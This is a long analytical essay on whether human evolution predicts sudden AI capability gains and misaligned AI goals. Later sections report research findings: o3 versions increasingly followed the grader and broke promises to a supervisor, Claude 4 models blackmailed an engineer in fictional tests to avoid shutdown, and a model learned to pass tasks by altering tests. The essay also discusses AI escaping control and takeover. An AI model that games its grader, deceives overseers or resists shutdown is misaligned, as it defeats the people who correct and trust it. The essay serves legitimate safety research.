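Hanson attributes human dominance to culture. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he argues that culture brings only minor benefits until a species can support enough of it. Chimpanzees have some culture but not enough to reach that point. He thinks humans passed it because language let them share ideas precisely, their hands were free and they ranged widely. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that several modest improvements to the brain made this possible, without a clear difference in architecture.

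Population figures support him. Our species was already about 290,000 years old when farming began, yet there were fewer than 10 million people. There are now more than 8 billion, so the population has grown at least 800-fold while brains have stayed about the same size.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known advocate of cumulative culture, which lets a group know more than any member could work out alone. He points out that clever people do badly without it. Patel's 2025 interview *Joseph Henrich* recounts that stranded European explorers regularly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. The explorers Burke and Wills died in Australia in 1861 after living largely on nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The local Yandruwandha people also ate nardoo, but prepared it in ways that seem to have made it safe.

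Cassava, a root crop, releases cyanide unless the cook scrapes, grates, washes and rests it in the right order. Someone who skips a step may notice nothing wrong, because the poison can take years to cause harm. Such a recipe survives only if people copy it faithfully without understanding it. Economist Brad DeLong's *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape* quotes a summary of Henrich's view that infants' skill at "mindlessly copying others" was the small change that made culture possible. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent and these steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, while the children tended to copy them.

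Henrich thinks brains also mattered. As know-how accumulated, people who could learn more of it had more surviving children, so culture selected for bigger brains, which could hold more culture.

If the human leap came from starting to accumulate knowledge, AI cannot repeat it, because language models start with human knowledge. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if a machine could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, so culture works only together with better brains. He also doubts that humans have gained most of what sharing knowledge can offer, since we pass it on slowly, in words, and may be only 1% of the way past the threshold.

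A simple model helps to judge this. Suppose that each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. The total eventually settles at

1/(1 − r) units.

If each generation discovers 1 unit of knowledge, a species that passes on nothing never has more than 1 unit, one that passes on half of its knowledge approaches 2, and one that passes on 99% approaches 100. The greatest gains come when transmission is nearly perfect, which favours Yudkowsky's view. However, people with libraries already lose little of the knowledge that matters to technology. They are limited more by how much one person can learn, and AI may have a real advantage there.

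### Children and apes on the same tests

Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested the cultural explanation in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what another person was trying to do.

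On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. Humans therefore seem to begin with a special talent for learning from others, rather than with better reasoning about everything. A child of this age already has a brain nearly three times the size of an adult chimpanzee's, but this had not yet given the children an overall advantage on the physical tasks.

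Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children were tested by a member of their own species with a parent nearby, while the apes were tested by a member of another species through a barrier. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have argued that such experiments confuse species with upbringing, since the children had spent their whole lives with people who talked and played with them. Apes that grow up in close contact with people do better on some social tasks. The groups also differed in age, since some of the apes were adults and the children had barely begun to develop. Human adults would easily outscore apes on the physical tasks, but they would also have had decades of culture, so testing them would not separate the two explanations.

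The opposite experiment, raising an ape among humans, is more informative because it shows that access to human culture is not enough without a brain that can absorb it. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee, Viki, as if she were their child. After years of coaching she could say about four words. Her vocal anatomy was part of the reason, but apes that learned signs instead did not go on to build up knowledge as children do.

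The evidence best fits an account in which fairly small changes made brains able to absorb and extend culture, and culture then produced most of the growth in human abilities over hundreds of thousands of years. The brain changes had such large effects because they opened up an enormous unused opportunity. A forecaster who expects AI to jump in the same way needs to identify a similar opportunity that developers have so far missed.

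### An ability that selection had ignored

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to think developers will not miss an easy improvement. Natural selection favoured apes that survived and reproduced in forests, where a talent for advanced technology was almost useless. Chimpanzees are bad at technology partly for this reason, so their failure doesn't show that technology requires a far better brain. Once toolmaking and culture began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, selection could improve these abilities quickly. A graph of technological ability would show a long flat line followed by a sudden rise, even if general intelligence had improved steadily.

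AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. If an easy change would make AI much better at science, somebody will probably have sold a cruder version earlier. Christiano therefore expected AI to have a noticeable effect on the economy before it could have an overwhelming one. As a test, he predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At a more usual 3%, doubling takes about 23 years.

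Developers cannot always target usefulness directly, though. Pretraining rewards predicting text, and GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt appeared without anyone designing it. Usefulness can also jump while skill improves smoothly. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one job in 38,000. At 99% it finishes 37% of them, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. But shorter jobs become possible earlier and longer ones later, so AI's usefulness across the economy may still rise gradually.

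### The dispute over the sharp left turn

Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's ability jumps and its alignment fails at about the same time. His precedent is the human brain, which evolved on the savanna but turned out to be capable of physics.

Pope answered that human progress accelerated when culture began to save some of the learning that death had erased, and that AI never had this bottleneck. Assume that a brain makes two learning updates per second. In a 20-year generation it makes about 1.2 billion, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about

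1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

times faster than it would through genes alone.

AI companies don't discard learning on this scale. They put most of a model's training computation into one large run, not into millions of small networks that they soon delete. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of its computation. Pope sees no billion-fold gain that a new method could suddenly unlock. He thinks the worry wrongly generalizes to AI from a flaw peculiar to evolution.

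In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objects that animals have many ways of passing on what they have learned or made. Parents teach, offspring imitate, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of a monkey's brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as evidence of a large capacity for imitation. If so many species can pass on what they learn, it is odd that only humans gained so much from it.

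Kulveit prefers to see culture as a second evolutionary search, which began when ideas spread from brain to brain faster than they died out and led to the discovery of fire, symbols and trade. Our ancestors may have had the capacity to pass ideas on but lacked a crucial idea. In his toy example, anyone who can repeat one particular string of 128 bits gains a 50% advantage in reproduction. Apes might have been able to repeat such a string long before one of them stumbled on it, and the change would then have been abrupt. One reader replied that animals cannot pass on much general knowledge of the world without symbolic language. That is probably true, but Kulveit answered that language is just the kind of invention that could cause a sudden change. He doesn't claim to know what happened, but he argues that Pope's conclusion requires an understanding of the human leap that nobody has.

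Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that Pope's own account includes something much like a sharp left turn. Pope accepts that AI could advance suddenly if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks both look very similar to humans teaching one another, which Pope says caused the human leap. He also argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would count this as evidence against a sudden jump in AI, so the leap that did happen must be at least some evidence for one.

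Pope replied that the degree of resemblance doesn't matter. The question is how much more likely the human leap was if learning systems have a general tendency to improve abruptly than if they have none:

new odds = old odds × P(leap, given the tendency) / P(leap, given no tendency)

Pope reads Soares as putting the first probability close to 1 and the second close to 0, which would make human history strong evidence for the tendency. Pope himself puts both close to 1, because he thinks removing such a severe bottleneck would have caused a leap even without the tendency. Human history would then barely change the odds of the tendency.

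This makes Kulveit's doubt important. Someone who thinks culture had only a 50% chance of causing a leap if there were no general tendency should double their odds that the tendency exists, which would raise a 20% probability to 33%. Human history is then some evidence for a jump in AI, but their forecast still depends mainly on what they already believed about AI.

### Learning that AI systems lose

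Pope wrote his essay before developers trained models to reason at length. He said that to repeat the human leap for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learning process on purpose, give it about a billion times as much computation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Long reasoning is a small step in this direction. The lifetime of learning in Pope's example has about 40,000 times as many steps as a session of 30,000 tokens. Developers can also reinforce the individual steps of a successful attempt, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. And unlike a newborn, a model begins each session with everything it learned in training.

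The loss of learning is more serious after training. Kulveit noted that GPT-4 does not retain what you explain to it in one conversation when you open another. A million copies of a model that each work for eight hours gain as much experience as one person in about 4,000 years of full-time work. Notes and retraining save only part of this experience. If researchers enabled models to learn continually from all of it, they would remove a bottleneck similar to the one that culture removed. Continual learning is the most plausible candidate for the missed opportunity, but nobody knows how much of the lost experience is worth keeping.

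### How sudden has progress been?

By broad measures, AI has improved quickly but fairly smoothly. Effective compute has grown steadily, and in 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the task length would grow from one hour to about 380 hours, or more than nine working weeks, in five years. So even smooth progress may leave little time to prepare.

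Whether a change counts as sudden also depends on the timescale. The rise of civilisation was extremely slow for the people who lived through it, but the 12,000 years since farming began are 0.2% of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. There is no good reason to apply the same percentage to the 70 years since AI research began, which would give about seven weeks.

The likeliest cause of a much sharper acceleration has no precedent in human evolution, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky compared the two situations with equations. If researchers of constant ability improve a system at a steady rate m, its ability after time t is y = mt. If the system does the research itself and its ability sets the rate of improvement, then

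dy/dt = my, so y grows as e^(mt).

That is exponential rather than steady growth. But if each improvement is much harder than the last, progress could slow even with the system doing its own research.

AI systems already do some of this work. For example, one of the agents in Prime Intellect's experiment slightly improved on the best human method for training a small language model quickly.

Steady automation could still produce a sharp acceleration near the end. Suppose that AI takes over a fraction f of all research work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes

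1/(1 − f)

times as fast. Raising f from 20% to 50% increases the speed only from 1.25 to 2 times the original. Raising it from 90% to 99% increases it from 10 to 100 times. Pope likewise expects a sharp upward bend at about the time when AI contributes more to research than people do. This reasoning does not depend on anything that happened to apes.

An AI would also have to invent new methods to keep improving itself without human ideas. Prime Intellect's agents tuned a design that people had written, so their success is little evidence that they could invent new methods.

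So far, events have matched Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's, since useful but flawed systems have appeared long before any overwhelming one. Hanson's record is mixed. In a live debate in 2011, he compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because of everything in it rather than its street plan. Yudkowsky thought one or two insights into the design of minds might let an AI in a basement outcompete the world. Today's systems needed a vast amount of human knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they acquired it through one general learning method, whereas he thought intelligence would require many more specialised tools.

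### Gorillas and power

People also use the comparison with apes to argue about who will be in control. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, quotes a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for our power over other animals, so machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful relative to us. Bostrom's example was the gorilla, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Brock objects that this leads listeners to picture helplessness without identifying the abilities that would cause it or explaining how a machine would use those abilities to gain power over people who resist.

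An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla. People endanger gorillas with guns, farms, mines and roads, which are products of culture and large populations. To endanger people, an AI would likewise need computers, money, machines or human helpers, and its opponents would have to be unable to cut them off. It might get these resources much faster than our ancestors got theirs, because it would start with human knowledge and could work through existing companies and networks. But people can design AI, test it and decide what it has access to, at least while they remain in control of it, whereas gorillas could do none of this with humans.

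Hanson also points out that the winners' advantage has shrunk with each great transition. Chimpanzees could not copy what humans had learned, but foragers could take up farming, and countries that industrialized later could copy the first ones. He therefore expects innovations in AI to spread too, instead of leaving one system far ahead. Yudkowsky answers that people cannot install a better design for their own cortex, so even if AI systems shared every improvement with one another, humans might still be left out, as chimpanzees were.

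When one species has great power over another, the weaker one's fate also depends on what the stronger one chooses to do. The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa had fallen to about 250 by the early 1980s, but it rose to about 600 by 2016 because people chose to protect them. To predict our own fate from the gorillas', Bostrom would also need to know what goals the machines would have.

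## Does evolution predict what AI systems will want?

Forecasters use evolution to predict the goals of AI systems in two ways. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a precedent for training, which they expect to produce AI systems with aims that their developers did not choose. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among AI systems is itself natural selection and will favour selfish systems. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong, because the first is about what a system learns to want during training and the second is about which systems spread.

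### The argument from sweeteners and contraception

Our ancestors' taste for sweet food led them to ripe fruit, which gave them energy, and their desire for sex led to children. Natural selection favoured both desires because of these results, but it did not give people a desire to spread their genes as widely as possible. This hardly mattered while sweet food provided energy and sex led to children. Then people invented reliable contraceptives and sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy.

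Yudkowsky and Soares reason from this history roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection, which rewards only results, built minds that want the things that led to those results at the time.
2. Once these minds had new options, they found ways to get what they wanted without the results.
3. Gradient descent also rewards results, whatever wants lie behind them.
4. An AI will therefore probably want things that went with high scores in training, and will pursue them in unintended ways once it has new options.

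The argument challenges the natural assumption that developers will end up with friendly AIs if they keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way. AI Frontiers describes this assumption in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

We can't tell from these steps what an AI will want. Someone who had studied apes' taste for fruit could not have foreseen sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict" but also "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025). These claims are compatible, just as you can be almost sure that your lottery ticket will lose without knowing which one will win. But the second claim needs an extra premise, that very few of the goals training could produce would be good for people. Human evolution is a single case, so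 it can't show how rare such goals are.

The argument also doesn't require an AI to hate anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect.

*The evolution argument sucks* accepts that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another, but disputes how badly this went in the human case. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, and the drives that distract us from reproduction may also have helped to build the industrial civilisation that now supports 8 billion of us. This is a fair point about the past, but recent trends are less favourable to our genes. At 2024 birth rates, South Korean women would have about 0.75 children each, compared with the 2.1 or so needed for a steady population, so each generation would be little more than a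 third the size of the one before.

According to the same critique, evolution could hardly have done better, because genes cannot easily specify a desire for something as abstract as genetic success. Selection had to work through simpler desires. A language model, by contrast, learns what honesty and helpfulness are from human writing before developers start to train its behaviour. That removes one obstacle, but a model could understand a goal without having it, just as biologists who know what natural selection favours still use contraceptives.

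### What developers can do that evolution could not

The philosopher Will MacAskill accepts that a system in new surroundings may not do what its training rewarded, but he thinks evolution is a poor guide to how hard this will be to prevent. Developers will be trying to make AI that keeps pursuing its intended goals in unfamiliar conditions, whereas evolution had no comparable aim of making creatures that would keep maximising reproduction. Developers can watch an AI in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape it in fine detail and examine some of its internal workings. They can also train it away from a general desire for power, which evolution often rewarded.

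Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misstated the argument. On Gillen's reading, evolution supports only the opening claim, that the link between what a training run rewards and what the system ends up wanting is complicated and poorly understood. Yudkowsky and Soares then add claims about AI itself. They think developers will struggle to detect and fix many of the complications, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected at length, learned much more or built other AIs. They write that if all the complications were easy to see and fix, their warning would be that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

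This reading makes the argument more reasonable but gives evolution only a small part in it. MacAskill's list then challenges the claims about detecting and fixing problems, and only evidence about AI can settle those claims.

It is especially hard to test what an AI would do if it could escape its developers' control. Developers cannot safely give it that power to find out, and a staged test works only if the AI believes it is real. Evolution is a useful warning here, because contraception became common only after people gained abilities their ancestors never had.

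### Breeding instead of evolution

In 2022 Christiano wrote that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers shape training deliberately. He thought that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely show these traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until their descendants were far more capable than people today.

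Breeding can change behaviour quickly. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported that 18% of the pups in the tenth generation were in the tamest class, meaning they eagerly sought human contact. By 1999, when she wrote, the figure had reached 70 to 80%.

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that selection works only on what the selector can detect. Tigers, for example, gained nothing by being green instead of orange, because the deer they hunt can't tell the two colors apart. Developers may likewise be unable to see some traits of an AI. Dog breeders also get traits they did not seek, such as the breathing problems of flat-faced pugs. And they start with an animal they know well, while a neural network could behave much more strangely than any dog.

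These are good reasons not to trust an AI just because it passes a fixed set of tests. They don't make blind evolution a better comparison than breeding, because a breeder who notices that pugs struggle to breathe can select for longer noses. Developers also guide training in far more detail than any breeder can guide breeding, and can train abilities, such as speaking fluent English, that nobody could breed into a dog.

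### Control over the network itself

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook the most important difference between evolution and AI training. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, while gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly. They therefore compare evolution to designing a learning program and letting it train a network on its own. In their view, unexpected quirks in the resulting network are unsurprising and provide little evidence about what happens when developers train a network directly.

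This is a strong objection to treating evolution as a measure of how far an AI's goals will stray. But control over parameters is not the same as control over goals. Suppose that a network could come to have either of two goals, A or B, and that both lead to the same actions in every training task. Then

L(A) = L(B),

where L is the measured error, and the training program has no reason in the scores to prefer one to the other, however finely it can adjust the parameters.

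The result need not be random, though. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that training an AI twice might produce different preferences each time, but research on neural networks has found a good deal of regularity. Gradient descent tends to find relatively simple solutions. In 2022, Luca Moschella and colleagues found that separately trained networks can represent information so similarly that part of one can work with part of another after a simple conversion, without further training.

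A simple and repeatable solution can still be the wrong one. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with an agent rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right. This result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's basic point better than contraception does, because it comes from an artificial network. It also suggests that people can foresee some unintended goals by looking for simple rules that fit the training data.

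### Learning within one lifetime

Barnett and colleagues think AI training is most like a single person's learning, since both directly change the network that controls behaviour. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too. They conclude that, in this case, training does produce the intended values.

Raising a child is a closer comparison to training an AI than evolution is, but not an entirely reassuring one. Evolution disposes children to care what others think and to adopt the customs around them, while an AI has no such disposition except what it picks up from human writing. Some children also learn to follow a rule only when an adult is watching. On the other hand, developers can choose what to reward, whereas parents cannot change what their child finds rewarding, and a child may enjoy bullying however well the parents behave.

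Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence from real AI systems. The book's online supplement lists some cases, including a Claude model blackmailing people in a test, another cheating on programming tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare, and human rather than alien. They are right that the cases don't show alien goals. But developers didn't choose these behaviours, so the cases still support the weaker conclusion that training can produce something other than what developers intended.

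Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison everyone. But nobody selected the coworker from millions of candidates for seeming generous. An AI's good behaviour is still evidence about its goals, but it is weaker evidence when the situation resembles those the AI was trained on.

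### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to push companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to AI agents, because those that don't will lose to rivals that do. He expects them to then copy the agents that get the best results. He argues that even if some developers build AIs that care about people, others will build less caring ones that outcompete them.

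Hendrycks argues from two premises, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which leads the mothers to mate again sooner. Evolution also produces cooperation, mostly between relatives or between animals that can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that such cooperation would protect us from AIs that are not our relatives and eventually need nothing from us.

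The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet them all:

- **Variation.** Different companies and users will have different AI agents.
- **Retention.** New systems resemble older ones, because developers modify, copy or imitate what already exists.
- **Differences in fitness.** Some systems spread more than others, for instance because customers find them more useful, or because they only appear more useful.

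None of these conditions mentions genes, and neither does the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and a bar or an E marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how strongly having more of the trait goes with leaving more copies. The last term covers changes to the trait during copying.

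One of Hendrycks's examples is an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". Suppose that 10% of agents have the looser rule, and that companies make 1.1 copies of each of these for every copy of a law-abiding agent, because they earn more. The covariance is 0.009 and the average number of copies is 1.01, so in one generation the share with the looser rule rises by

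0.009/1.01 ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

Now suppose that developers also retrain a quarter of the new copies with the looser rule to obey the law. The last term becomes

−(0.1 × 1.1 × 0.25)/1.01 ≈ −2.7 percentage points,

and the share falls by 1.8 points overall. The equation holds either way. Whether selfish agents spread depends on who decides which agents to copy and what to change in them.

### Domestic and feral AI

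The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich build their reply on this dependence in *The Selfish Machine?*. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Most breeds are still friendly, because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, and Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching from the broad meaning of "natural selection", which covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, to the narrower meaning of blind selection.

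Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated by this standard, because companies decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Companies also have reasons to remove models that deceive people or seek power. But a domesticated AI isn't always safe, since an army might develop AI to kill, just as people breed some dogs to fight.

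Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not force companies to breed selfish AIs. They point out that air travel has become much safer in a competitive market, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. They concede that AI has far more uses than either technology, and that engineers understand it less well. But breeders successfully changed plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked.

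The comparison with aviation is weakest where a customer benefits from an AI's bad behaviour. A crash harms the airline's passengers and is widely reported. An agent that quietly deceives a regulator or a competitor may benefit the company that uses it, so the market would not select against it. Laws and inspections might deter such deception if inspectors could detect it.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it was supposed to explain. They think Hendrycks needs to explain why selfishness would build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, though they do not deny that AIs might deceive people.

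They do agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral". If AIs copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could take over. This might happen by accident or because someone set up such a contest on purpose. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version for general readers, Boudry (2025) says that Hendrycks's paper made him take this danger more seriously. Boudry also notes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation that farm animals had already evolved. AI systems have no such evolutionary past, though they do learn from the writing of humans, who have one.

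AIs that designed their own successors would fit neither description. People would no longer control the AIs' reproduction, but the selection would not be blind, because the AIs could plan. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect such planning to favour selfishness by default. The outcome would depend on what the AIs already wanted, and so on what their training had produced.

### Do models learn to please the grader?

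In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist Doomimir offers human evolution as his empirical evidence about AI. Simplicia had hoped instead for research on actual neural networks, which is now available.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied models from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. They wanted to know whether a model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed would earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The two usually coincide in training, so behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

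The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewarded one style of programming and users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party liked but not how AIs behaved. If a model cares about the grader, the two copies should write different code.

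The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader more, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, the results changed comparatively little during the run.

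They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the model also believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

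Training that rewards cheating had a related effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks that it could pass by altering the tests. On one measure of programming style, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

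These findings support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that rewarding good behaviour need not produce a desire to behave well, but they fit the details of the human case less closely. People want sweetness and sex rather than reproductive success, while the late version of o3 seems to have learned to aim at something very close to the score itself. It could do so because it had a concept of a grader, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Researchers had predicted this kind of goal years earlier, which counts against the idea that an AI's goals are practically impossible to foresee.

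The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the rise was smaller and less certain on some of the tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The method cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to get something else.

The results are a reason for caution about Boudry and Friederich's comparison, because a breeder who selects for obedience may get an animal that obeys only when it expects someone to judge it. But the results don't show that competition produces selfish AIs, since the developers still chose both the tasks and the rewards.

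### Training that carries over

Developers have also had some success in giving models better aims. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that training rewards probably did not cause this. Safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in these unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

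They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

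In a very different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which was not itself tempted, gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

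In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. The stories were not about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training used only tasks designed to teach the model to avoid harm.

This weakens the pessimistic argument from evolution. Natural selection could not explain to our ancestors why reproduction mattered, whereas developers can train a model on reasons, and the effects can extend to situations quite unlike the training examples. If the models learned to misbehave partly from fiction, that also supports Barnett and colleagues' view that the bad behaviour has human origins.

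The results don't show that the models now have the right goals, because the tests measured behaviour in a limited set of invented scenarios, and a model that aimed to please its graders might pass them too. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They tested whether the benefits last, but without the kind of reinforcement learning that made o3 more sensitive to its grader.

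The history of the Claude models is at least as informative about the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics as the experiments are. Anthropic found a dangerous trait in one generation and greatly reduced it in later ones, as the comparison with domestication would suggest. But it also learned how selection can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations resembling the blackmail test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew on the newer methods. Claude drafted and revised much of the experimental training data, but people still decided which versions to keep.
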